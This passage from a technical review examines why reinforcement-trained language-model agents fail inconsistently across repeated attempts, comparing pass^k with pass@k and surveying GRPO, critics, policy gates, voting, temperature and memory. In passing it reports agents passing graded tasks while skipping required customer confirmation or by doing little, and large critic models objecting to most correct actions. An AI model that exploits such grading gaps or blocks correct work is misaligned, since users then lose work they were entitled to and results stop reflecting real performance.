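Training changes a model's parameters in small steps along the gradient, the direction that raises the average reward fastest. This gradient is the average of the gradients for each task. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains that training for pass@k would multiply each task's gradient by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the model's chance of solving the task in one attempt. This favours tasks that the model rarely solves. For pass^k, the multiplier is k·pᵏ⁻¹, because a tiny rise in p raises pᵏ by k·pᵏ⁻¹ times as much. Training for average success has a multiplier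 of 1 for every task.

With k = 8, the pass^k multiplier is 0.06 for a task with a 50% success rate and 5.6 for one with a 95% success rate. The same small improvement in success rate therefore raises pass^k about 90 times as much on the 95% task as on the 50% task, but ordinary training gives both improvements equal weight.

Ordinary training can raise an agent's average success rate while making it less reliable. Because all tasks share the same parameters, an update that improves success on one task can lower it on another, as Barakat and colleagues show. Suppose one task rises from 20% to 60% while another falls from 100% to 80%. The average rises from 60% to 70%, but pass^8 falls from 50% to 9%. Barakat and colleagues tested mathematics and coding problems and did not measure pass^k, so their results don't show how often agents lose reliability this way.

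### How a group of attempts changes the model

DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each attempt with a group of attempts at the same problem. Many later recipes are variations on it. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) sets out how GRPO weights each attempt. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0. The program subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the attempt's "advantage". The update makes the model more likely to produce the text of attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to produce the text of those with a negative one.

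Suppose seven attempts out of eight succeed. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each success has an advantage of 0.38 and the failure has an advantage of −2.65. The update strongly discourages what the model wrote in the failed attempt. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

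A group is therefore useful only if its results are mixed, and with N attempts the chance of that is

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Success rate on the task | Groups of eight with mixed results | pass^8 | Multiplier for pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.4% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 57% | 43% | 3.8 |
| 95% | 34% | 66% | 5.6 |
| 99% | 8% | 92% | 7.5 |

At a 95% success rate, only about a third of groups are usable, even though the agent would still fail at least one of eight customers about a third of the time. The two figures match because, on a task the agent usually solves, a group is usable when it contains a failure. As pass^8 approaches 100%, the share of usable groups approaches zero. At a 99% success rate, it takes about 13 groups, or just over 100 attempts, to get one usable group. Groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used, raise the usable share at 99% from 8% to 15%, but each group requires twice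 as many attempts.

Even so, GRPO does not undervalue nearly solved tasks, because when a failure does appear, its large advantage makes up for the groups without one. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the average update from groups of eight would be 7/8 of the true gradient at every success rate. With the division, a task at 95% success gets about 1.3 times the weight of one at 50%, as does a task at 5%. Pass^8 would favour nearly solved tasks far more. Progress over the last few points is slow because average success has little room to improve, and erratic because all the evidence comes from rare failures.

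Some recipes also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, and under such a penalty even perfect training would leave some failures. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best possible model under this penalty. The formula implies that perfect training multiplies the odds of success on each task by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, a task that starts at 50% ends at 88%, which gives a pass^8 of only 36%. With β = 0.1, it ends above 99.99%, so a weak penalty does little to prevent consistent success.

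### Recipes that set easy tasks aside

Groups of attempts with identical results use computing time but give the model nothing to learn from, so some developers try to avoid them. Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to call tools and found that only about 20% of the tasks produced mixed results. They removed tasks that were too easy or too hard from one of their datasets before training. During training, they also skipped tasks whose attempts had all succeeded in the previous pass or passes through the data. This made training much faster without lowering average scores.

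The agent had not fully solved every skipped task. For most of the training, if all attempts at a task succeeded in one pass, the chance that they would all succeed in the next was above 80% for single requests and above 90% for tasks from conversations. So up to a fifth of the skipped single requests, and up to a tenth of the skipped tasks from conversations, would have produced at least one failure in the next pass. An agent has to eliminate these failures to raise its pass^k.

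Plyusov and colleagues also reduce the influence of easy tasks, but their aim is to stop the model from losing rare solutions. Their method multiplies each group's advantages by (1 − share of successes)^γ, where the developer chooses γ. With γ = 1, a group with seven successes out of eight has one-eighth of its usual influence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the method raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. However, it also shrinks the correction after a rare failure. Matrenok and colleagues show that training directly for pass@k similarly restrains learning on tasks the model already solves reliably.

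### The argument that training makes agents more consistent

Much recent research finds that outcome-rewarded training makes models repeat themselves too much, an effect called "sharpening". Matrenok and colleagues define it as concentrating probability on solutions the model could already readily produce. They argue that raising a success rate from 90% to 100% is often much easier than raising one from near zero to 10%, because the model only has to do more often what it already does. If they are right, ordinary training should make success nearly certain on many tasks, even though its objective does not favour those tasks.

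Suppose a model has two methods. Method A always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the other 30%, while method B does the reverse. Before training, the model uses A on 70% of its attempts and B on 30%, whatever the task. Method A is rewarded more often, so training raises its share of attempts to 95%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 58% | 68% |
| pass@8 | 98% | 80% |
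| pass^8 | 4% | 46% |

After this training, the agent succeeds far more consistently on tasks that need method A. On tasks that need method B, its success rate falls from 30% to 5%, so eight attempts are no longer likely to include one that works. This leaves a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep the best worse off, but a company whose customers get one attempt each is better off overall.

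In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves a general result about models of this kind. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for training on results that a program can check. If each method can solve some tasks that no other method can, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one task, because making one method more likely makes another less likely. This does not hold if one method does at least as well as the others on every task, since the model can then switch to it without lowering its success rate on any task.

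If a further condition holds, the untrained model is guaranteed to overtake the trained one in pass@k when k is large enough. The condition is that the hardest tasks depend on methods whose average success is below the untrained model's average. The example meets it, because method B solves 30% of tasks and the untrained model averages 58%. Without this condition, the trained model may still do worse on some tasks, but its pass@k need not fall below the untrained model's at any k.

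*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports this crossover. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, and sampled 256 answers to each test problem.

| Attempts allowed (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% |

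The figures after training are averages of three training runs, each of which scored slightly below the untrained model at k = 256. The overall drop was under one point, but the losses were concentrated on problems that the untrained model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts but could often solve at least once in 256 attempts. In a separate diagnostic test, pass@256 on such problems fell by 39 points.

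Zhou attributes these losses to a lack of evidence during training. When a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. The rare correct approach can fade as training on other problems changes the shared parameters. Likewise, when the model succeeds on 99% of attempts, 92% of groups contain no failure.

Plyusov and colleagues add that even a group with mixed results can miss a rare approach. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and 2% of all attempts succeed by an unusual method. By their formula, 84% of groups of eight have mixed results but no example of the unusual method, compared with 48% of groups of two and 8% of groups of 128. In their simulation, the total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but at medium sizes it became concentrated on fewer of the correct answers. Losing the alternatives does no harm to someone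 who needs one right answer every time.

These studies do not report pass^k, but Zhou's results on MATH500, an easier set of problems, are enough to show that it rose. Pass@1 went from 34.5% to 74.1%, and pass@4 went from 61.0% to 88.4%. Four attempts with mixed results include between one and three successes, which puts limits on pass^4:

- It is at most (4 × pass@1 − pass@4) / 3, which was 26% before training.
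- It is at least 4 × pass@1 − 3 × pass@4, which was 31% after training.

Outcome-rewarded training therefore raised every-attempt success on these problems, as the sharpening argument predicts.

These results may not extend to agents. Liu's model assumes a fixed set of methods and one method per attempt, whereas an agent can switch methods after a tool returns an unexpected result. Training might also teach an agent a habit that helps with nearly every request, such as rereading the policy before a write action, and the theorem does not rule out such gains. Liu's only check against a real model uses Zhou's published curves, which come from experiments on one family of models with no tools, customers or policies. The crossover on Omni-MATH appeared only between 64 and 256 attempts, far more than an agent gets at any customer's request.

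### A coding agent before and after reinforcement learning

The KTH experiment on SWE-bench Verified allows a more direct test because it includes both Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B after further reinforcement learning in the R2E-Gym scaffold. The table gives Bjarnason and colleagues' figures for the settings where they report pass^5 for both models. The ratio is the share of tasks solved at least once that were solved in all five attempts.

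| Scaffold and temperature | Model | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 / pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym, recommended | Qwen3-32B | 7.3% | 23.9% | 44.1% | 0.17 |
| | DeepSWE-preview | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% | 0.29 |
| R2E-Gym, zero | Qwen3-32B | 6.7% | 22.3% | 42.4% | 0.16 |
| | DeepSWE-preview | 8.1% | 19.2% | 34.4% | 0.24 |
| nano-agent, zero | Qwen3-32B | 6.8% | 16.4% | 28.8% | 0.24 |
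| | DeepSWE-preview | 7.3% | 20.4% | 36.2% | 0.20 |

In R2E-Gym at the recommended temperatures, pass^5 more than doubled and the ratio rose from 0.17 to 0.29, so training made the agent more consistent. But pass@5 also rose by almost nine points, which sharpening alone would not explain. Within five attempts, DeepSWE-preview solved tasks that Qwen3-32B usually failed to solve in five, although Qwen3-32B might have solved many of them with more attempts.

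The share of tasks with mixed results barely changed, from 36.8% before training to 37.4% after. The agent became fully reliable on some tasks and went from rarely to sometimes solving others.

The recommended temperature is 0.6 for Qwen3-32B and 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview, so that comparison mixes the effect of training with a difference in settings. At temperature zero, the gains in consistency were much smaller. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a lower average than Qwen3-32B and solved fewer tasks at least once, but the number of tasks it solved every time was slightly higher. In nano-agent, a scaffold it had not trained in, its average was four points higher than Qwen3-32B's, but its pass^5 was only half a point higher and the ratio was lower. Half a point is two or three tasks out of 500, a difference small enough to be chance.

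The shortage of usable groups near a 100% success rate cannot directly explain most of the remaining inconsistency. In R2E-Gym at the recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview succeeded on about half of its attempts at tasks with mixed results. If most of those tasks had a 95% success rate, nearly all the mixed sets of five attempts would have contained four successes. At a 50% success rate, 99% of groups of eight attempts would still contain both successes and failures, so the model could learn from them.

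However, the tasks in a benchmark should not appear in an agent's training. An agent could succeed 99% of the time on its training tasks, leaving hardly any usable groups, and still succeed only half the time on new tasks. More training on the same tasks would then help little, even though the agent's benchmark results still varied widely. The KTH figures are compatible with this explanation but do not test it, because they do not include success rates on the training tasks.

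### Other proposed causes

Training on final outcomes may leave agents inconsistent in following rules that the reward does not check. A grade like τ-bench's is the same whether or not the agent asks for confirmation before a correct refund. Training on such a reward does not favour asking over not asking, so the agent may go on asking only some of the time. This explanation is still a conjecture. The skipped look-ups in *PersonaChatBench* are consistent with it, but that study did not examine how the models had been trained.

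An agent that trains with only one simulated customer may learn to rely on how that customer words requests. The best evidence is a small experiment in *Not Every User Says It All*, in which each copy of an agent did better with the customer it had trained with. That result is suggestive at most, and it concerns average success rather than pass^k.

**Errors that compound over many steps.** Small error rates add up over a long task. If a task takes 20 steps and any error ruins the attempt, a pass^8 of 90% requires the agent to get all 160 steps across eight attempts right 90% of the time. If errors are also independent, the agent can make only about one error per 1,500 steps.

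Outcome-rewarded training may make this problem harder to fix, though this is less certain. One plausible reason is that GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so a successful attempt reinforces its mistakes along with its good decisions. In the τ-bench conversation where GPT-4o booked three checked bags without asking how many the customer was bringing, this training would have rewarded the guess. Over many tasks, training should discourage the habit, because guessing fails whenever a customer brings a different number, but one successful booking doesn't reveal the mistake.

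Liu and colleagues found that training on conversations does not necessarily help. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on about 700 examples each, one on examples from conversations and the other on single requests. On BFCL's conversation tasks, the original model scored 22.7%, the copy trained on single requests 20.2% and the copy trained on conversations 15.9%. They suggest that mistakes early in the training conversations made the later examples misleading, but they trained each copy only once and did not test this explanation.

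Longer reasoning gives two attempts more chances to diverge before the model acts, but the available evidence leans slightly against the conjecture that this makes results less consistent. On τ-Banking, GPT-5.2 was if anything more consistent with reasoning than without. Liu and colleagues also found that keeping a model's earlier reasoning in the conversation raised its scores on BFCL's conversation tasks by about 2% to 5%.

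**Confidence in wrong decisions.** In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking to choose among answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for information and admitting that it cannot help. They measured the model's uncertainty by its perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the words in its response. Before training, correct decisions tended to have lower perplexity than wrong ones. Training made this difference less distinct, and the paper's measure of the problem rose from 34.5% to 70.2%.

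The paper's introduction describes those percentages as the proportion of cases in which a decision was wrong but uncertainty was low. Its results section instead calculates them as the overlap between the perplexity distributions of correct and wrong decisions, which is the area the two distributions share divided by the total area they cover. A rise to 70.2% therefore means that the model's confidence had become a much poorer guide to whether it was right, not that 70% of its wrong decisions were confident ones.

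Unsupported tool calls fell from 41.5% to 5.7%, but the rate of wrongly answering without a tool rose from 17.1% to 24.8%. Overall accuracy rose from 69.4% to 72.5%. When the researchers added their method, TRUST, which also rewards the model for being less certain of wrong decisions than of correct ones, the overlap was 35.3% and accuracy was 80.8%.

The loss of separation is well documented for this one small model, but its connection to inconsistency is conjecture. The experiment rewarded single decisions rather than the outcome of a whole task, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure pass^k. A model that is confident in a wrong decision would tend to repeat it, so the task would fail on every attempt rather than only on some. Such a mistake could also be hard to correct through training, because if every attempt in a group makes it, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing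 from them.

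## Methods for raising every-attempt success

Ordinary training that rewards outcomes does little to remove the last few failures on tasks that an agent nearly always completes. Developers have therefore tried changing the training, adding checks before an agent acts, comparing several attempts and letting agents learn from mistakes they make in use. In many tests of these methods, researchers reported only average success. When they measured pass^k, it sometimes stayed flat while the average rose, or moved in the opposite direction.

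### Objectives that weight tasks differently

*Beyond the Mean* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) proposed a training objective called Multi-Moment Policy Optimization (MMPO), where "policy" means the model being trained, not a set of written rules. If f is the chance that one attempt at a problem fails, ordinary training minimises the average of f. The main version of MMPO minimises the average of f + f² + f³ + f⁴. Adding 1 to that sum gives the expected number of attempts if someone stops at the first success or after five attempts. MMPO therefore trains a model to find a correct answer in fewer attempts, which is closer to the goal of pass@k than to that of pass^k.

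A small improvement on a problem counts 1 + 2f + 3f² + 4f³ times as much under MMPO as under ordinary training. The multiplier for pass^4 is 4p³, where p is the success rate.

| Success rate on the problem | Ordinary training | MMPO | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 8.15 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 1 | 3.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.23 | 2.92 |

MMPO gives more weight to hard problems, whereas pass^4 gives more weight to nearly solved ones. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, among models with the same average success, their objective ranks highest the one whose successes are spread most evenly over problems. This ranking is wrong for pass^k, because evenly spread successes give the lowest pass^k for a given average.

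Zhang and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models with eight attempts per problem and tested them on five benchmarks, all in mathematics. With MMPO, the larger model had an average success of 47.6% and a pass@16 of 66.2%, compared with 45.0% and 62.2% with GRPO. The smaller model's average success was 0.8 points higher with MMPO. MMPO needs no extra attempts, because it only reweights the ones that GRPO already makes. Zhang and colleagues do not report pass^k, which may have risen along with the average.

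Replacing failure with success in the formula would give an objective that favours pass^k, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Performance fell substantially when they added powers of f above the fourth, which they attribute to the noise in estimating high powers from a few attempts. An objective aimed at pass^8 might have the same problem, because it would need the eighth power of p.

*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) provides more direct evidence on every-attempt success. It also covers mathematics but lets the model call tools. Reinforcement learning increased the share of problems with most or all of 16 sampled answers correct, and one algorithm raised the share with all 16 correct substantially more than the others did. In one version of the training, however, the model made only about one tool call per attempt.

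### Training on attempts that a critic has checked

Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, tested a training method on customer-service agents and measured pass^k. It takes place in three stages:

1. Qwen3-32B attempts each of 500 τ-bench retail training tasks five times. Other Qwen models then label every action as valid or faulty and explain why. They look for invented facts, broken rules and wrong tools, and can consult the correct solution.
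2. A small model, the critic, learns to reproduce these labels and explanations from only what the agent knew at the time.
3. Qwen3-32B attempts the tasks again while the critic reviews each action before it takes effect. A small agent then learns to imitate the attempts that succeeded.

The relevant comparison is with an agent that imitates successful attempts made without a critic. The table gives results on τ-bench's 115 retail test tasks.

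| Model | Training | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| | Successful attempts | 27.6% | 12.2% |
| | Successful attempts with a critic | 26.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 14.1% | 5.2% |
| | Successful attempts | 27.6% | 12.2% |
| | Successful attempts with a critic | 30.0% | 14.8% |

For the 4B model, the critic slightly lowered average success but raised the number of tasks solved in all four trials from 14 to 19. The 4B agent had a higher pass^4 than Qwen3-32B, whose best was 13.1%, although the larger model's average was nine points higher. These differences amount to a few tasks, so the experiments need repeating with fresh training runs.

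The gain did not carry over to every other business. On the airline tasks, which were not used in training, the 4B model's pass^4 fell from 24.0% to 12.0%. Some of that drop may come from the grading. Many airline tasks require no change to the database, so an untrained model can pass them by doing little, and training on retail tasks may have made the model more likely to act. On simulated telehealth requests, pass^4 rose from 10% to 30%, but that test had only 20 tasks.

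The method also requires about 5,000 attempts by the larger model and labels for every action in half of them. Preferably, each training task also has a correct solution, which a company would have to write if it didn't already have one.

### Training with disrupted tools

Agents can also fail because tools time out or have misleading descriptions. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 22 such disruptions from bug reports and earlier studies and applied them to 199 requests that each require one correct tool call. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on about 4,000 examples with typos, duplicate tools or misleading descriptions, and compared it with the same model trained on undisrupted examples.

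The trained model's accuracy on disrupted requests was 46.3%, against 40.4% for the comparison model, and the two were about equally accurate on ordinary requests. The training included no timeouts or server errors, yet the trained model also handled these better, failing in 702 of 1,194 cases, against 808 for the comparison model. It gave up without making another call in 240 cases, against 380, but made a wrong call in 462, against 428. The training had made the model more persistent and also slightly more accurate when it tried again, with 52% of its new calls correct, against 47% for the comparison model.

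Better recovery from faults could raise pass^k a good deal. Suppose a fault occurs in a quarter of trials, and an agent always succeeds in the rest. Recovering from 80% of the faults instead of half would raise its pass^8 from 34% to 66%. But Zhou and colleagues tested single requests rather than whole tasks, ran each once at temperature zero and did not measure pass^k. They trained only a 3B model. Whether the method makes a full agent more consistent is untested.

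### A place to think between steps

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change what it does before it acts. In 2024, Yao and colleagues gave agents a "think" tool, which adds a piece of text to the conversation record. The tool fetches no information and changes nothing in the database, so it only lets the model reason between steps. It did not improve performance, and they suggested this may be because most models had not been trained for that kind of reasoning.

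Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) reported the opposite for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same benchmark. Anthropic ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times in four setups. In the extended thinking setup, Claude reasoned before starting its response but had no think tool.

| Setup | pass^1 | pass^5 | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool nor extended thinking | 33.2% | 10.0% | 5 |
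| Think tool | 40.4% | 10.0% | 5 |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 16.0% | 8 |
| Think tool with written guidance | 58.4% | 34.0% | 17 |

The tool alone raised average success by seven points but did not raise pass^5. Both measures rose substantially only when Claude also received written guidance to list the relevant rules, check that it had all the information it needed and verify its plan. The guidance included worked examples on cancellations, baggage allowances and payment methods.

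The two reports conflict less than they appear to, because Yao and colleagues describe adding a tool, and Anthropic's results show that a tool without guidance achieved little on the airline tasks. Different models may explain the remaining disagreement. Anthropic did not test the guidance on its own or with extended thinking, so the experiment can't show how much the tool itself contributed. The worked examples spell out some of the airline's hardest rules and might have helped without the tool.

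On retail tasks, the tool without guidance raised average success from 78.3% to 81.2% and pass^5 from 58.3% to 62.6%. The pass^5 gain amounts to five of the 115 tasks. Extended thinking scored slightly below the basic setup on both measures.

The think tool lengthens the prompt and the model's output. Anthropic found no benefit from it when a task needs only one tool call or several at once, or when the instructions are simple. Anthropic has since improved extended thinking and now recommends it over the think tool in most cases.

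### Rules written in code

Reasoning makes a model more likely to apply a rule, but the model can still miss it. A gate, which is a program that checks each tool call before the call runs, applies the rule the same way every time. If a call breaks the rule, the gate blocks it and returns the reason to the agent.

A gate that blocks forbidden actions can raise pass^k, the chance that all k trials of a task succeed. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels an ineligible ticket in 30% of trials and correctly leaves the booking alone in the rest. Its pass^8 on that task is 6%. A gate that always blocks the cancellation raises this to 100%, as long as the agent accepts the refusal and makes no other mistake. If the gate's rule is wrong and blocks an action the task requires, every trial fails.

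*LEANGUARD* (2026) shows how much work a gate involves. It turns the retail, airline and telecom policies of τ² into 45 rules covering 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A language model drafts the rules and people correct them. The rules cover only the parts of each policy that a program can enforce at the tools. For example, a gate can check whether a customer has travel insurance, but it can't check a reason for cancelling that appears only in the customer's own words. Two of the rules are stricter than the policy they came from.

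A gate can also block actions in runs that would have succeeded. *NOMOS* (2026), which also compiles written policies into gates, measures this before deployment by replaying recorded runs. In airline runs that passed, the worst rule would have refused five of six bookings because it did not find the customer's confirmation. The worst retail rule would have refused 12 of 38 calls.

Some of those refusals may have been right. τ-bench's grading does not check for confirmation, so an agent can break that rule and still pass. An agent can also recover from a refusal by asking the customer and repeating the call. But if the gate does not recognise a clear "yes", it can make a reliable agent fail every time. A developer has to read the refused calls to tell which is happening.

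### Clarifying questions and checks scaled to the harm

An agent can ask the customer for a missing detail, which neither more reasoning nor a gate can supply. If a customer has two credit cards and the agent guesses which to charge, it will be right half the time and have a pass^8 of 0.4%. Asking which card to use could make it right every time, but it adds a turn to the conversation, and some customers leave before the agent has finished.

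Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, published in October, treat a question as one of several precautions an agent can take before a tool call. The others include checking the call again, trying it in a copy of the environment and asking a person to approve it. CASEL, their method, asks a question if the request is too unclear. Otherwise it picks the option with the lowest total cost:

cost = chance of error × harm if wrong × share of errors that remain + cost of the precaution

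The table applies the paper's nominal settings to three actions, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. Harm is on a scale from 0 to 1. A dash marks an option the method does not allow for that kind of action.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Act at once | Check again | Try in a copy | Ask for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.028 | – | – |
| Make a reversible change | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.048 | – |
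| Make an irreversible payment | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.096 | – | 0.061 |

The agent would read the record immediately, test the reversible change on a copy, and ask for approval before making the payment. A method based only on the chance of error would treat all three actions alike.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulation with no language model, where each run had 20 actions. With the same amount of computing, 7.0% of runs included a seriously harmful error under CASEL, compared with 14.8% when the precautions went to the actions most likely to be wrong. Task success was slightly lower under CASEL (47.0% against 48.8%) because it puts less effort into mistakes that do little harm. A simpler method that ranked actions by chance of error times harm reduced the share of runs with a seriously harmful error to 5.8%, but sent 45% more actions to a person.

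In a separate test, 10% of actions lacked some information about what the user wanted. Clarifying questions cut the share of harmful runs from 19.1% to 8.4%.

These results depend on assumed figures. For example, the simulation assumes that asking a question removes 95% of the errors caused by missing information and that checking again removes 58% of errors. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every precaution, harmful runs under CASEL rose to 21.0%. The simulation never repeats a task, so it has no equivalent of pass^k. Its results support concentrating checks on write actions that could do serious harm, which is a different aim from completing more tasks on every attempt.

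### A checker and one retry

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, and a checker rejects 80% of its failures and 5% of its successes. After a rejection, the agent starts over, and its second result is final.

On the first attempt, 85.5% of tasks succeed and pass the checker (0.9 × 0.95). The checker rejects another 12.5%, of which 4.5 points were successes and 8 points were failures. The agent succeeds on 90% of the retries, which adds 11.25 points and brings overall success to 96.75%. Pass^8 rises from 43% to 77%. This requires one check per task and a second attempt for one task in eight.

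If c is the share of failures that the checker catches and w the share of successes that it wrongly rejects, one retry changes the success rate by

p × (1 − p) × (c − w)

The gain in success rate here is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.75, or 6.75 percentage points. A checker that rejects successes at the same rate as failures adds nothing, and one that rejects successes at a higher rate than failures lowers the success rate.

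A second retry raises success only to 97.6%, and unlimited retries only to 97.7%, because the checker accepts some failed attempts. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which makes a similar calculation for robots, also finds that each retry adds less than the one before and that the checker's accuracy limits the total gain.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the 10% of attempts that fail are all on tasks the agent never solves, p(1 − p) is zero for every task and retrying doesn't help. The calculation also assumes that no attempt has done anything irreversible. If half of the failures the checker catches had already caused permanent damage, success would be 93.2% and pass^8 would be 57%. Rejecting a successful attempt can also cause harm, because the retry could issue a second refund. The check therefore has to come before any write action.

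### What happened with real critics

Saeidi and colleagues tested checks of this kind by having a critic review each of Qwen3-32B's actions before it took effect. If the critic objected, the agent received the critic's explanation and could revise the action. The results are averages across four kinds of customer service.

| Critic | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, with instructions only | 22.8% | 6.0% |
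| Qwen3-235B, with instructions only | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, with instructions only | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| Trained 4B critic | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| Trained 8B critic | 30.4% | 19.5% |

The three large models made the agent worse on both measures. They objected too often, which lengthened the conversation and led the agent to make needless revisions. In the study, GPT-4.1 objected to about two-thirds of correct actions, while the trained 8B critic objected to about 15%. Even at 15%, if objections are independent, the 8B critic will challenge at least one of ten correct actions about 80% of the time, so the agent also has to be able to defend a correct action.

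With the 8B critic, pass^4 rose by eight points while average success (pass^1) fell by about one, so a developer who looked only at pass^1 would have discarded the critic. The evidence is still thin, because two of the four test sets have only 18 and 20 tasks but count as much as the larger ones.

Adding a critic to an agent already trained on checked attempts did not reliably help. For the 4B agent on retail tasks, it raised pass^1 from 26.1% to 28.3% but cut pass^4 from 16.5% to 9.6%. For the 8B agent on airline tasks, it doubled pass^4 from 6.0% to 12.0%. More rounds of revision always used more text but did not steadily raise reliability. Pass^4 was highest with three rounds for one agent and four for another.

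### Voting among attempts

Without a checker, a developer can run three attempts and go with the majority. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least two of three independent attempts are right is

3p² − 2p³

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a majority vote of three attempts succeeds with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting therefore raises a success rate of 0.8 to 0.896 but lowers a rate of 0.4 to 0.352. It helps only when p is above 0.5, because it makes the more common result even more likely.

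Voting can therefore raise pass^k much more than the average. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. With a vote of three, pass^1 rises only from 60% to 62.4%, but pass^8 rises from 8% to 21%. Voting makes the agent fail more often on the harder tasks, which hurts the customers who bring them but barely lowers pass^8, because those tasks contributed almost nothing to it before the vote.

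The formula assumes that wrong attempts agree with one another. If they all differed and the program broke ties at random, success at p = 0.4 would rise to 0.496 instead of falling. A shared misreading of the policy is more harmful because all three attempts will then tend to make the same mistake, and the vote will select it.

Agents have to vote on proposed actions, or on attempts made in separate copies of the environment, because three agents can't each issue a refund and then compare results. Voting on every step triples the cost, so it makes most sense for write actions. The comparison should also ignore differences that don't change an action's effect, such as the order of items in a refund call.

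### Why temperature zero is not a cure

Setting an agent's temperature to zero, so that it tends to give its most common answer, does not guarantee success on every attempt. Yao and colleagues used this setting for the agent in their 2024 runs, and GPT-4o's pass^8 still fell below 25%. The simulated customer ran at a temperature of 1, so its messages varied, and each new wording could lead the agent to a different decision. Rounding on the server can also change the agent's output even when the input is identical.

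Even if setting the temperature to zero removed all variation, it would only make an agent repeat itself. The model would choose the most likely token at each step, which may not lead to the most likely result. Suppose a model wrongly starts by cancelling a booking in 40% of attempts and correctly starts by checking the fare rules in the other 60%. If it has three equally common ways to begin the check, each accounts for 20% of attempts. At temperature zero the model would always cancel, and its success rate would fall from 60% to zero. With different probabilities, the same setting could raise success to 100%.

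In experiments, lowering the temperature has both raised and lowered every-attempt success. Setting it to zero nearly halved DeepSWE-preview's pass^5 with one scaffold in the KTH coding study, but removing random sampling raised pass^3 for two of the three models in the desktop tests. Developers should therefore test different temperatures, with pass^k as one of the measures.

### Learning from feedback in use

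An agent normally starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, so it can repeat a mistake indefinitely. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, July 2026) tested whether an external memory could prevent this without retraining the model. All three authors work for the company that makes the memory system.

The agent attempted each of the 97 τ-Banking tasks four times. After every trial, it wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into a shared store, which it could search in later trials. In one condition, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. In a third test, each model could read the finished store that the other model had built from corrections, but could not add to it.

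| Model | Memory | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| | Learns from verdicts | 10.3% | 3.1% |
| | Learns from corrections | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| | Reads Claude's finished store | 28.9% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 11.5% |
| | Learns from corrections | 39.7% | 16.5% |
| | Reads Mistral's finished store | 31.4% | 16.5% |

Corrections raised Mistral's average success to more than two and a half times its starting level, but its pass^4 did not change, largely because of the design. The store is empty in the first trial, and with only four trials, pass^4 counts a task only if the agent succeeds every time. An agent that fails a task, learns the rule and then succeeds three times therefore scores 75% on pass^1 and zero on pass^4.

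Tablan and colleagues report the hold rate, the chance that an agent that passes a task in one trial passes it again in the next. Mistral's hold rate was 88% when it learned from verdicts but only 65% when it learned from corrections. Corrections helped it solve many more tasks, but it failed about a third of those tasks in the next trial. The empty store explains why pass^4 stayed flat, but Mistral was also inconsistent on what it had learned. Claude's hold rate was 83% with corrections, compared with 70% without memory.

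The finished stores allow a fairer test of pass^4 because they don't change between trials. With Claude's store, the number of tasks Mistral solved in all four trials rose from three to nine. But the model that built the store had seen corrections for the same 97 tasks, so the test shows that the agent can apply known solutions to familiar requests, not how it would handle new ones.

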